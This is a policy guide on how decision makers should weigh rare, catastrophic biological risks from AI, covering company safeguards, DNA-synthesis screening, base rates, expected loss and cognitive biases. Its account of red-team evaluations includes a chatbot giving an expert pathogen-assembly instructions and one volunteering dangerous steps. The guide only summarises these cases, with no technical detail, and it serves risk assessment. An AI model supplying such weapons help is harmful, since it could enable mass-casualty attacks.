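# Judging Rare but Catastrophic Biological Risks from AI: A Guide for Decision Makers

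## The decisions at issue and the ideas needed to make them

Artificial intelligence (AI) can help biologists search the literature, plan experiments and design molecules, and it could give some of the same help to someone who wants to spread disease. No biological catastrophe is known to have happened this way. Such a catastrophe is a low-probability, high-consequence risk, meaning a harm that is unlikely in any one year but so large that it may still matter more than common harms. Governments and companies have to decide what to spend, restrict or forbid in response, with very little direct evidence.

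In May 2025 the AI company Anthropic faced such a decision as it prepared to release Claude Opus 4, a large language model (LLM). LLMs are trained mainly on text and are the kind of AI behind general chatbots and agents. Anthropic had not established whether the model could help enough with biological and other mass-casualty weapons to require stronger safeguards, but it applied them anyway. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, the company had judged that its previous model did not need them but that a near-future model might, and it kept the option of removing or adjusting them if further tests showed that Opus 4 fell short of the company's threshold. OpenAI and Google also added precautions that year. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that none of the three companies could any longer rule out that its models would help people with little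 scientific background develop biological weapons.

Nobody can run the decisive experiment that a sceptic might want to see before anyone pays to prevent the harm. "You can't test biology end to end", Steph Guerra of RAND, a US research organisation, told the Financial Times in an article that The Irish Times republished as *Artificial intelligence*, because the last step would be a person building a weapon. Testers can try out a cyberattack on isolated computers, but even partial tests in biology need slow and expensive laboratory work, some of it dangerous. Because the clearest proof would be an attack, waiting for proof is a bet too, though this doesn't show that any given safeguard is worth its cost.

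### Who decides, and what each can control

AI companies control what a model will answer, who may use it, and how closely staff watch the accounts. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all vet users before giving them access to advanced capabilities, and Anthropic redirects most biology and chemistry requests from its Fable model to an older model it considers safer. Companies can also see how people use the models, which governments mostly cannot. This activity can be hard to interpret. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had found about 35 potentially concerning research efforts in 30 days of activity. The people in its published case studies were working scientists, and the company could not be certain whether they meant harm, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*.

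The executive branch of a government can attach conditions to public money. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy on synthetic DNA, which is genetic material made to order from a digital design. Recipients of federal life-science funding will have to buy from suppliers that screen every order above a minimum length and verify the customer. The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out. A later administration could also revise it.

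Covering everyone else requires legislation. A bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026 would direct the US Secretary of Commerce to require gene synthesis providers to screen both orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. Leaders of American DNA manufacturers, whose firms would bear the cost of screening, signed an open letter asking for such a law, as did the heads of four AI companies, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

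Research funders can act earlier than any of these, because they can decline to pay for a study. Jay Bhattacharya, director of the US National Institutes of Health, said the July 2026 US policy on high-risk life science treats some categories of research as too risky to pursue and holds funders, among others, accountable for evaluating and reporting the rest (Nextgov, *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*, 2026).

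The same estimate of the risk may justify action by one decision maker but not another, because different measures are available to them. A company, for example, cannot stop a DNA order placed elsewhere, and a senator cannot retrain a model. Whether either should act depends on how much the available measure would reduce the danger, and on its expense and other drawbacks.

### Two routes from AI to biological risk

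LLMs could increase the number of people able to do harm. A general model can gather scattered information, explain it and suggest why an experiment went wrong, which matters most to people without training. Attacks have been rare partly because "most people don't want to do terrorism", as the researcher David Manheim says in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, and the few who do seldom have the expertise and resources. LLMs might give some of them the expertise they lack. How far they do so now is unclear, and a randomised trial published in February 2026 found no significant benefit to novices in the laboratory. One obstacle is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that is hard to write down and that people normally learn by doing.

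Biological design tools are AI models trained on biological data, such as protein or genome sequences, that researchers use to predict or design such sequences. They extend what skilled people can do, but a novice would struggle to use their output. Scientists at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, for example, used genome models to design 16 new, working viruses that infect bacteria, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. Those viruses do not infect people. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, stresses that a dangerous design is a digital prediction that harms no one until somebody makes it.

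The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), which summarises a meeting of more than 50 experts, describes the two effects as lowering barriers and raising the ceiling. Roughly, lower barriers make an attack more likely, and a higher ceiling makes the worst possible attack more harmful. The separation is imperfect, because a general model can help users operate a specialised one, but it still matters for policy. RAND (2026) argues that cutting off materials and information may stop a lone individual with few resources, whereas a state programme or a well-funded group can work around such barriers and may respond more to the cost of an attack or the odds of getting caught.

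Any restriction has to count the benefits of the same tools, and these are large. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* lists faster drug discovery, better design of messenger-RNA medicines and treatments fitted to the individual patient. It also gives a figure that shows the size of the opportunity: between 1950 and 2012 the number of drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, halved about every nine years. If AI reversed even part of that decline, a safeguard that slowed the work would cost lives too, though nobody would trace those deaths back to it. (The promised medicines still have to pass through laboratories and clinical trials, so physical bottlenecks slow the cure as well as the weapon.)

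AI could also help defend against disease. Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab, with £100 million of public money, is meant to use AI to detect outbreaks earlier and speed up vaccines and treatments, according to the government text in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*.

### The historical record, and how little it settles

Terrorists have rarely used biological agents, and most of their attempts failed or stayed small. *Going Viral*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, counts 38 events involving biological weapons among the more than 200,000 in the Global Terrorism Database from 1970 to 2019, or 0.02%. *Bioterrorism*, another study of the same database and years, counts 33 attacks, which killed 9 people and injured 806. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) notes that in a separate list of 42 incidents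 between 1972 and 2014, only the anthrax letters sent in the United States in 2001 killed anyone, causing five deaths. *Going Viral* finds no evidence of a successful mass-casualty attack by terrorists with a contagious agent. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that biosecurity specialists often cite, sought biological weapons, but it killed its 13 victims on Tokyo trains in 1995 with sarin, a chemical.

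States have done more harm with biological weapons. Millett and Snyder-Beattie count 18 cases between 1915 and 2000 in which states used or may have used them. One Japanese attack in China set off an outbreak that killed an estimated 30,000 people.

A base rate is how often an event has happened in a relevant set of past cases, called the reference class, which the analyst chooses. The 0.02% is a good base rate for the share of terrorist events that are biological, but a minister needs to know the chance of a catastrophe per year, which it does not give. Estimates of the frequency of biocrime and bioterrorism range from 0.35 to 3.5 incidents a year, but many of those incidents were hoaxes or threats, and no terrorist attack has killed a million people.

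Fifty years without an event is good evidence against a very high annual risk, but it barely helps distinguish a risk of 1 in 100 from one of 1 in 1,000. If the chance of an event is *p* each year and the years are independent, the chance of 50 years without one is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰. That is 95% when *p* is 1 in 1,000, 61% when it is 1 in 100, and about 8% when it is 1 in 20.

The calculation also assumes that *p* stays the same. Millett and Snyder-Beattie concede that estimates from history leave out technology that makes advanced weapons easier to build, which they regard as the main source of future risk. Better vaccines and diagnostics could reduce the risk. The record therefore supports only the conclusion that biological attacks have been hard to carry out on a large scale for the people who tried, with the means they had.

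### Expected loss and the limits of a single number

A probability is a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how likely an event is. For an event with no precedent, it is a judgement, because there are no past cases to count. Expected loss is probability multiplied by loss, summed over the possible outcomes. A 1 in 1,000 chance of 1 million deaths has an expected loss of 1,000 deaths (0.001 × 1,000,000), the same as an event certain to kill 1,000 people.

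Adding up all the outcomes matters because the rarest can account for most of the expected deaths. Suppose a threat carries a 1 in 100 chance of 1,000 deaths and a 1 in 10,000 chance of 10 million. The smaller disaster contributes 10 expected deaths and the larger one 1,000. Real attacks may follow a similar pattern. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite research on chemical and biological terrorism in which an attack that kills ten times as many people is about a third as likely, so each tenfold increase in size adds roughly three times as many expected deaths as the one before. They offer this as a rough extrapolation, and it relies heavily on a thin record. If it is even approximately right, an average taken from small incidents leaves out most of the expected deaths.

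It can be reasonable to treat a certain loss of 1,000 lives differently from a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing a million, even though the expected losses are equal. One reason to give the second danger more weight is that a million deaths at once might do more than a thousand times the harm of a thousand deaths, because hospitals, food supply and public order could fail together and recovery would take far longer. There are also reasonable grounds for giving it less weight. A programme that halves the certain toll saves 500 people every time, and officials can check that it worked. A programme that halves the 1 in 1,000 chance also saves 500 lives in expectation, but it makes no difference in 1,999 cases out of 2,000. The 1 in 1,000 figure is also an estimate, and if it is wrong by a factor of ten, the expected loss could be 100 deaths or 10,000. But it is hard to defend treating a 1 in 1,000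 chance as zero because it feels like zero.

Doubt about a risk estimate can change the overall probability. Suppose an expert estimates an annual risk at 1 in a million, but there is a 1 in 10 chance that she has made a mistake and the true figure is 1 in 1,000. The overall probability is then about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times her estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possible mistake. This is why Millett and Snyder-Beattie say that uncertainty about a very small risk should not reassure anyone. The same arithmetic can lower alarming estimates. If a forecast of 1 in 5 has an even chance of being wrong, and the true figure would then be 1 in 1,000, the overall probability is about 1 in 10.

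One way to judge whose estimates to trust is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of 100 events a 10% chance, about 10 of them will happen. Nobody can check a forecast of 1 in 1,000 per year this way within a lifetime, so any evidence of forecasters' skill has to come from their forecasts on other questions.

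Deep uncertainty means that the parties cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model that would produce them. The debate over biological risk from AI is close to that now. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, told the Financial Times that there was no scientific consensus on the level of risk. In the same article, Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety anticipated a possible "societal-scale bioweapon incident in the next year". Averaging such conflicting estimates does not help much. If one adviser puts the chance of a million deaths at 1 in 100 and another puts it at 1 in 100,000, the expected deaths are 10,000 and 10. The average is about 5,000, which is roughly half the higher estimate, and neither adviser would defend it.

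People also make errors that do not cancel out when more opinions are averaged. If ten officials estimate a quantity whose true value is 100 and their answers range from 60 to 140, the average may be about right. If their answers all fall between 20 and 60, the officials share a cognitive bias, which is a systematic rather than random error in judgement. Biases can make a danger seem smaller or larger than it is.

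### Risk awareness and alarm

In this report, risk awareness means noticing a risk, judging its size and uncertainty well, and acting in proportion. It differs from worry, so a calm official who has funded sensible precautions may be more aware of the risk than a frightened one who has funded none, or the wrong ones.

Governments can neglect risks they know about. The Belfer Center recalls that before COVID-19, governments knew pandemics were possible and had received plenty of warnings, but were still unprepared. Delay is a particular problem for biological risks from AI because some safeguards take years to build and test. RAND argues that waiting until the danger is undeniable would leave protections lagging behind what AI can do.

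Overreaction does damage too, some of it lasting. The American BioWatch programme, which monitors city air for biological agents, repeatedly raised false alarms over naturally occurring microbes. The Federation of American Scientists notes that this undermined trust in the system and complicated rapid response. Fear can also grow without a matching rise in danger. *Going Viral* judged that the pandemic had probably changed perceptions of bioterrorism more than bioterrorism itself. Attention to AI can also crowd out the rest of biosecurity, as CSET points out when it observes that people could already cause biological harm without AI.

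It is hard to judge whether Anthropic's choice in 2025 was proportionate. The absence of an attack since then does not show that the safeguards were justified or that they were unnecessary, because even at an annual risk of 1 in 100, a year without an attack was the most likely outcome with or without them. In the company's favour, the measures were narrow and reversible. But Anthropic acknowledged that they would sometimes block legitimate questions, and whether the choice was proportionate depends as much on how much useful research they prevented as on the size of the danger.

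## Why rare catastrophes are ignored or exaggerated

In 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases of what it regarded as biological misuse of its models. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, says that most people who read such a disclosure conclude either that AI has made biological weapons frighteningly easy to get, or that the safeguards worked and there is nothing to worry about. He cites no survey, but both reactions are familiar. Neither follows from the disclosure, which does not establish how much the models could have helped the people involved or what those people would still have been unable to do.

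Psychologists have found habits of judgement that can lead people to either ignore or exaggerate rare catastrophes. People's own experience, the latest news and the feelings a danger arouses all affect which they do.

### What comes to mind

People often judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called this shortcut the availability heuristic. In 1973 they tested it by asking people whether a word taken at random from an English text is more likely to begin with R or to have R as its third letter. Most people chose the first letter. More words have R in third place, but words that begin with R are much easier to recall. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, collected this and many of the other classic experiments in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008).

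The shortcut works well when a person's memories are a fair sample of the world, but news coverage is not a fair sample. In a 1978 study, Lichtenstein and colleagues asked people how often various causes of death occur. People thought accidents and disease killed about the same number, though disease killed about 16 times as many. They also wrongly thought homicide killed more people than diabetes or stomach cancer. Combs and Slovic then tallied the deaths reported in two newspapers and found that people's errors closely followed the coverage, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.89 (1 would be a perfect match). This doesn't prove that the newspapers caused the errors, since editors and readers may find the same deaths interesting.

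People tend to judge a catastrophe that has never happened by the nearest thing they can remember. The geographer Robert Kates suggested in 1962 that people on flood plains cannot picture a flood worse than those they have lived through, and that managers treat the largest recent flood as the most they need to plan for. Burton and colleagues later reported that dams and levees reduce the number of floods but raise the average yearly damage, because people apparently feel safe and take fewer precautions, so each remaining flood does much more damage. People can make the same mistake about biological attacks. Someone who remembers that the anthrax letters killed five people may take that as roughly the size of the problem, even though attacks larger than any terrorist has managed may account for most of the expected deaths.

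Attention in Washington has sometimes followed events in the way Kates described. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the White House removed all the staff from the office created to lead the American response to a major outbreak, and the office came back as Ebola spread in Africa in the spring of 2026. The availability heuristic would produce this pattern, but so would a sensible response to news of an outbreak. Broader cuts to public health spending may explain why the office lost its staff.

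Availability can also make a danger seem larger than it is. In a 2025 review of biases in judgements about AI, Davies and Roy-Stang predict that people may think AI more dangerous just after watching a film about killer robots, and less dangerous after watching one that portrays AI favourably. They also expect people to underestimate unprecedented disasters, because no one can recall one. They propose experiments to test these predictions but do not report any.

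### Small samples and probabilities treated as zero

Even someone with a perfect memory would have trouble judging rare events, because one person's experience is a small sample. Hertwig, Barron, Weber and Erev (2004) compared people who read the odds of a gamble with people who learned them by sampling the outcomes. Those who sampled chose as if rare outcomes were less likely than they were, while those who read the odds tended to give rare outcomes too much weight. Psychologists call this difference the description-experience gap.

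People ignore rare outcomes partly because their own small samples often give no sign that those outcomes are possible. If an outcome has a 1 in 10 chance and somebody samples seven times, the chance of never seeing it is 0.9⁷, or about 48%.

The same thing would happen over a career. Suppose officials in many countries each serve for 20 years, and a disaster has a 1 in 100 chance of happening in each country each year. About 82% of the officials will retire without seeing it (0.99²⁰). About 17% will see it exactly once, which is five times the true rate. The average rate across all the officials will match the true rate, but hardly any of them will have experienced a rate close to it. Most will think the precautions were a waste, and a minority will think they were badly inadequate.

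Some people who make decisions about AI and biology know the risk mainly from experience, and others mainly from description. An engineer at an AI company may have seen many harmless biology questions and no attack. A minister may never have looked at a user's conversation but has read a briefing about what an attack could do. If the results from simple gambles carry over, the engineer will tend to give misuse too little weight and the minister too much, even if neither has been careless or misinformed.

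People who read the correct probability may still not use it. Howard Kunreuther, an economist who studied disaster insurance, argued that people often treat a probability below some threshold as zero and then ignore the possible loss. Yudkowsky notes that people refuse flood insurance even when subsidies bring its price far below fair value. Suppose a house has a 1 in 100 chance each year of a flood that would do £200,000 of damage. The expected loss is £2,000 a year, so insurance at £1,000 a year costs half the expected loss. An owner who rounds 1 in 100 down to zero would still think the insurance was worth nothing. Over 30 years, the chance of at least one flood is about 26%, which far fewer people would round down to zero.

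An owner may have good reason to refuse insurance if she expects the government to pay for the damage, which Trout (2025) calls "charity hazard" in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*. Trout also describes firms whose assets would not cover the harm they could cause. A company worth £10 billion that caused £1 trillion of damage could lose at most 1% of that amount, so it has a financial reason to spend too little on prevention even if it estimates the probability perfectly. When a company neglects a catastrophic risk, outsiders can't tell from that alone whether its managers misjudged the danger or correctly judged how little of the damage the company would pay for.

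### Optimism about plans

People can accept that disasters happen and still expect their own work to go well. Buehler and colleagues (1994) asked psychology students near the end of a year-long project when they would submit their theses, and when they would do so if everything went as badly as it could. On average the students took 55 days, which was 22 days longer than they had predicted and 7 days longer than their worst case. In a later study only 45% of students finished by the date they had been 99% sure of meeting.

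Newby-Clark and colleagues (2000) found a likely reason. When they asked people for a realistic forecast and a best-case forecast, the answers were indistinguishable. People seem to picture the plan working and leave out the delays, partly because there are many possible delays and each is unlikely on its own.

A company that expects to finish its safeguards before its models become dangerous is making this kind of forecast, and so is a government that expects screening of DNA orders to be in force by a certain date. A late thesis inconveniences a student, whereas a late safeguard leaves a period with no protection. Trout argues that overconfidence and availability bias are common in the AI industry, which is young and has many start-ups backed by venture capital. This is plausible, but Trout works for a company that insures AI risks and recommends a form of compulsory insurance. (The company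 did not fund the research.)

Optimism about plans can also exaggerate the threat, because an analyst who pictures each step of an attacker's plan succeeding will overestimate the danger. Yudkowsky reports that people tend to overestimate the chance that seven events will all happen when each has a 90% probability. If the events are independent, that chance is about 48%, so an attack with seven such steps would fail more often than it succeeded. People also underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely things will happen, so an analyst who considers only one type of attacker and one route can underestimate the danger.

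### Dread and the loss of proportion

In 2002, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described what he called probability neglect. When a danger arouses strong emotion, people concentrate on how bad the outcome would be and give little thought to how likely it is. Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001) had found a related pattern in experiments that compared emotional outcomes, such as an electric shock, with sums of money. Probability had less effect on people's valuations of a possible shock than on their valuations of a possible loss of cash. One explanation is that the thought of a shock is about as unpleasant at a 1% chance as at 99%, while people are more inclined to calculate when the outcome is a sum of money.

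Yudkowsky cites a survey by Carson and Mitchell (1995) as a case of scope neglect, the tendency to respond weakly to the size of a problem. Carson and Mitchell asked people what they would pay to deal with a risk from chlorinated drinking water. When the stated risk rose from 0.004 to 2.43 deaths a year per 1,000 people, a factor of about 600, the average amount rose from $3.78 to $15.23, a factor of four. A payment in proportion to the risk would have been about $2,300. Many households could not spare that much, but tight budgets can hardly explain why people stopped at $15. Dread may also have had little to do with it, since chlorinated water is not especially frightening.

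If people's concern barely changes between a 1 in 1,000 chance and a 1 in 100,000 chance, their response will be wrong for at least one of them. Whether they do too much or too little then depends on how strongly they react to the danger itself. A biological attack involves contagion, malice and an invisible agent, so it can easily provoke a strong reaction in someone who pictures it, but it may provoke none in someone who sees it only as a row in a table of risks.

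Feelings also link judgements that should be separate. The affect heuristic is the habit of using an overall good or bad feeling about something to judge its particular qualities. Finucane and colleagues (2000) gave people information about the risks or the benefits of technologies such as nuclear power. People who came to see the benefits as larger also judged the risks to be smaller, and people who came to see the risks as larger judged the benefits to be smaller, although the information gave them no logical reason to change the second judgement. Time pressure made the effect much stronger, presumably because people in a hurry rely more on the feeling.

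The habit of taking high benefits as a sign of low risk, and high risk as a sign of low benefits, is particularly misleading for biological AI. The ability to design a better medicine may also help with designing something harmful, so benefits and risks probably rise together. A minister who has just visited an AI drug-discovery company may worry less about weapons, and one who has just had a threat briefing may think less of the medicines, although neither has learned anything that justifies the change.

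Specialist knowledge seems to help people judge risk, but only within their specialty. Ganzach (2001) found that financial analysts expected unfamiliar stocks to have either high returns and low risk or low returns and high risk. For stocks they knew, they expected higher risk to go with higher returns, as economic theory predicts. An official who knows a lot about disease but little about AI may be like an analyst judging an unfamiliar stock, and so may an AI executive who knows little biology.

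An expert's fear can still be useful evidence. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) reports that David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, found his exchange with one chatbot "chilling", partly because it volunteered dangerous steps he had not asked about. Relman knows which questions should be hard to answer, so his alarm reflects a technical judgement. Most readers cannot check that judgement, even if they share his alarm. SFist also reports that experts still think an attack would take significant expertise, and Relman has said that scientists disagree about the level of risk.

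### The test tubes at the White House

In April 2023 Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, briefed White House officials on how AI could help people make dangerous viruses. He brought a small box holding a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could have caused a pandemic if assembled correctly, and a chatbot had supplied the recipe, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024). The description of Bloomberg News' podcast episode *The Threat of AI-Made Bioweapons* calls the visit a "stunt" that alarmed officials and alerted them to the danger.

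Somebody else seems to have questioned the chatbot. Dance's *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons* reports that Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked ChatGPT in 2023 to help him assemble a deadly pathogen, and that it gave him accurate instructions. Esvelt put the unassembled pieces into test tubes and packed them in a box, which a colleague took to a White House meeting. If this was the box that Casagrande carried, as seems very likely, the chatbot's user was an expert who had warned about synthetic biology for years and could tell a good answer from a bad one.

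The box was reasonable evidence that a chatbot of that time could give an expert accurate instructions, and that such an expert could get the ingredients. The ingredients were easy to get because controls on their sale are weak, which would be worrying even if chatbots did not exist. The box did not show that an untrained person would have known what to ask, that Esvelt needed the chatbot, or that anyone could have turned the contents into a working pathogen. To find out, researchers would have to compare what people who use a chatbot and similar people who use only the internet can do in a laboratory.

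Casagrande himself described similar limits that December in a submission to a US Senate forum, *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific* (2023). Anthropic had hired his firm to look for dangerous knowledge in its models. The firm wrote several dozen questions and asked the models each one at least ten times. The models often made mistakes or invented answers, but answered almost every question accurately at least some of the time. Casagrande wrote that these results did not show whether the knowledge would be enough to enable an attack, or whether a chatbot was a better source than a search engine or a library.

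Casagrande's firm had also worked with RAND on a small comparison in which teams planned an attack on paper. Teams with a chatbot did significantly better on the operational parts of the plan than teams with only the internet, but not on the scientific parts. Casagrande called the result preliminary because so few teams took part, and said nobody had yet run a comparison large enough to settle the matter.

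Later accounts have been less cautious. RAND wrote in a commentary that the prop, a box of unassembled ingredients, had sent officials a powerful message about how rapidly AI had "collapsed the barriers" to engineering devastating bioweapons. The box is too little evidence that the barriers have collapsed. Later in the commentary, RAND wrote that they "have been lowered", which is much easier to defend.

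The prop still had some value. In early 2023 few officials had much reason to connect chatbots with pandemics, and a memo would have competed with many others. A memorable object is a good way to get a risk onto the agenda, provided that somebody then finds out how large the risk is. Casagrande also had evidence of a trend, which the box couldn't show. His team asked current and earlier versions of a model more than a dozen questions, either 10,000 times in total or 10,000 times each (his wording allows both), and found the earlier versions significantly less able to answer them. He inferred that a study a year earlier would probably have rated the risk as low, and that models able to give real help with misuse might arrive within a year. The trial published in 2026 found no significant benefit to novices in the laboratory, which is a reason to doubt that answers quickly lead to practical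 ability, but it doesn't show that he was wrong about how fast the answers were improving.

Hearing about one demonstration repeatedly can persuade people as much as hearing about many. Davies and Roy-Stang describe the illusory truth effect, in which people come to believe a claim because they have encountered it several times, even if it contradicts what they already knew. People tend to underestimate how much this affects them. Repetition can also reassure people, for example when companies keep saying that their products are safe.

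Counting the same evidence more than once can greatly exaggerate a risk. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that chatbots give attackers substantial help, and then hears about a demonstration that is three times as likely to occur if they do as if they don't. She should raise her estimate to 25%. If she then hears about the same demonstration from two more people and mistakenly counts each account as separate evidence, she will reach 75%. CNAS's *AI and the Evolution of Biological National Security Risks* (2024) recounts that by 2024 the heads of leading AI companies were giving warnings about bioterrorism, and Vice President Kamala Harris had said that AI-enabled bioweapons "could endanger the very existence of humanity". Someone who hears similar warnings from a company, a politician and a newspaper needs to know whether they all come from the same source.

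### Yudkowsky's case, and what the experiments leave out

Yudkowsky argues that anyone who estimates the risk of a global catastrophe should know the research on cognitive biases, because people think about large questions in the same way as small ones. These systematic errors often persist when experimenters warn people about the bias or pay them to be accurate. In one experiment in China, the payment on offer was equivalent to three months' salary. People do not learn how to reason better just because the stakes are higher, so he sees no reason to expect better judgement when the survival of humanity is at stake.

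Some biases affect whether anyone acts on a warning. In an experiment by Latané and Darley, smoke came into a room from under a door. Of people who were alone, 75% left to report it. In groups of three, somebody reported it only 38% of the time, and people sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reported it 10% of the time. Part of the usual explanation is that people look at others to see whether there is an emergency, while the others do the same and try to appear calm. Governments also watch each other, and a ministry that takes its counterparts' silence as evidence of safety may be relying on ministries that are waiting to see what it does.

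Hindsight also biases how people judge a decision. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) described a real case in which a city decided not to hire someone to watch a drawbridge for blockages that could cause a flood. Of the people who knew only what the city had known, 76% thought a flood so unlikely that no precautions were necessary. Of those who also heard that a flood had happened, 57% thought the city had been negligent. When people were explicitly warned about hindsight, 56% still thought it negligent. After a biological attack, an inquiry would probably find warnings that look obvious, and officials who expect this have a reason to overspend on preventing a repeat of the last disaster.

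Yudkowsky acknowledges that, when he wrote, no experiments had studied how people think about existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival. Many participants in the experiments he cites were students, and they answered questions about spelling, dice and thesis deadlines. The results might not carry over to catastrophes, which Yudkowsky suspects people think about differently. He has noticed that people who would never consider hurting a child sometimes say that humanity may not deserve to survive. He labels this an anecdote, but if he is right, experiments on drinking water may be a poor guide to how people judge pandemics.

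A more serious problem is that the list of biases can explain almost any opinion. Availability, for example, can explain why one minister dismisses the risk, because no example comes to mind, and why another fears it after seeing films about such disasters. Decision makers cannot use this research to judge whether governments now worry too much or too little about AI and biology unless somebody first predicts which way a bias will push a particular group and then checks the prediction.

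Yudkowsky warns readers against using research on biases to attack their opponents. Taber and Lodge (2000) found that people with more political knowledge were more prone to biased reasoning about gun control and affirmative action, because they could raise more objections to arguments they disliked. Knowing about biases can have the same effect on someone who looks for them only in opponents. Yudkowsky advises showing that an opponent has the facts wrong before offering a psychological explanation. In a dispute about AI and bioweapons, that means first arguing about what the models can do and what an attacker would still need.

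### Whether officials do better

Studies of professionals suggest that knowing a subject is not enough to prevent these errors, so officials may make them too, even though they have experience, advisers and usually more time than students. In the early 1980s Tversky and Kahneman asked analysts at a forecasting congress how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked a second group how likely it was that this would happen and that Russia would also invade Poland. The second group gave significantly higher probabilities, although two events can never be more likely to happen together than one of them is to happen at all. This forecasting task is closer to a minister's work than most of the experiments are, and the result suggests that a detailed account of an attack can seem more probable because of its details.

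Experts in technical fields have made large errors too. Seven internationally known engineers predicted the height at which an embankment would make its clay foundation fail. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the correct height, but none of the ranges contained it. In another study Yudkowsky cites, physicians examined patients with a cough and estimated that those in one group had, on average, an 88% chance of having pneumonia, but fewer than 20% of them had it. The physicians may have overestimated the risk deliberately, since missing a case of pneumonia can be worse than ordering an unnecessary test.

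Sheffer and colleagues (2018) compared elected politicians with ordinary citizens in decision experiments and found the politicians at least as prone to several common errors. The politicians were more inclined than citizens to keep putting resources into a failing project and to favour whichever policy the researchers presented as the status quo. Their willingness to take risks also depended strongly on how the options were worded. This is good evidence that holding office does not cure bias. But the experiments did not test whether politicians ignore rare events or overreact to frightening ones, so we cannot tell from them which mistake a legislator is likely to make about biological risk.

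Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville found that policymakers responded more to good news about a development programme than to bad news, and took too little account of how uncertain the results were. Officials might make similar errors in biosecurity. An official who hopes that AI will bring growth might put too much weight on a reassuring trial, and people on either side of the debate might cite a comparison between a few teams as if it had involved hundreds of people. Development programmes are very different from bioweapons, though, and it isn't always clear what an official would count as good news about a rare catastrophe.

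Johnson argues that government agencies are likely to misjudge small chances of enormous harm when their own activities create the danger. In *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), he notes that American regulators frequently act against private companies over a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person. Yet in 2000 a government laboratory started a particle collider after one risk model had put the chance of creating a particle that could, in theory, eventually destroy the Earth at no more than 1 in 10,000. This was an upper limit, not an estimate, and the laboratory's experts later changed it to 1 in 100,000. Johnson relies on legal and economic reasoning rather than tests of officials, and he thinks self-interest explains part of the problem. His argument could apply to biology when an agency both funds risky research and judges whether the risk is acceptable.

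Officials also have procedures, which the participants in most experiments did not. In 2023 Panjabi learned that bird flu had infected a father and killed his daughter in a remote Cambodian village. The national security adviser asked whether to brief the president at once. If the virus was spreading between people, the government would have had to commit billions of dollars to vaccines and treatments within days. Panjabi told him to wait. His team had agreed before the alert that sustained transmission between humans would signal a real emergency, so they worked with health officials to compare data from nearby emergency rooms with earlier years, and found that the number of cases was not unexpectedly high.

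This is Panjabi's own account of a decision that turned out well, so it proves little about officials in general. But it shows how an office can respond to a vivid and frightening report without acting out of fear. The team could not tell from a child's death whether the virus was spreading, so they used the agreed test, which led them to data that could show this. Panjabi says nobody has agreed on comparable tests for AI and biology. He thinks such a test should be met by evidence that someone without advanced expertise had used AI to overcome an experimental problem, but not by a dangerous chatbot answer alone.

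### When inattention is reasonable

Some behaviour that looks biased in an experiment makes sense for a busy person. Suppose an office receives 200 warnings a year, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being serious, and can investigate ten. It must set aside the other 190, and in about five years out of six none of them will be serious. After a disaster, an inquiry would find the neglected warning and ask why nobody acted. Yudkowsky makes this point about the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after a seal failed in cold weather. Engineers had seen signs of trouble with the seals, but without hindsight NASA could have prevented the accident only by attending to every warning that looked equally serious.

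An office with limited attention can reasonably ignore most warnings, but it needs to consider more than probability when choosing which ones. If it discards every warning below 1 in 1,000, it will never look at the rarest disasters, which may account for most of the expected deaths.

It can also be reasonable to respond weakly to a warning from a source with something to gain. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is seriously dangerous, then hears a warning from a group that depends on donations from worried people. If the group would issue the warning 90% of the time when the danger was real and 60% of the time when it wasn't, she should raise her estimate only to about 14%. If the warning came from an independent laboratory that was just as likely to give it when the danger was real, but only 10% likely to when it wasn't, she should raise her estimate to 50%.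 An observer who saw only her weak response to the group might accuse her of neglect. Some experiments suggest that people do reason a little like this. Davies and Roy-Stang cite evidence that how much people rely on base rates depends on how trustworthy they find the data.

Distrust is especially useful when the claimed losses are huge. If officials ranked warnings only by expected loss, an adviser could get a warning to the top of the list by inflating the predicted number of deaths. Officials should therefore ask for evidence of the size of the loss as well as its probability, and discount figures that nobody can support. They should treat reassurances the same way. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic told reporters that the chatbot answers described by SFist reflected publicly available information and did not enable real-world harm. All three companies sell these chatbots, so an official who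 distrusts warnings from people who profit from alarm has as much reason to ask the companies for evidence.

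## Stating the risk as a question that can be answered

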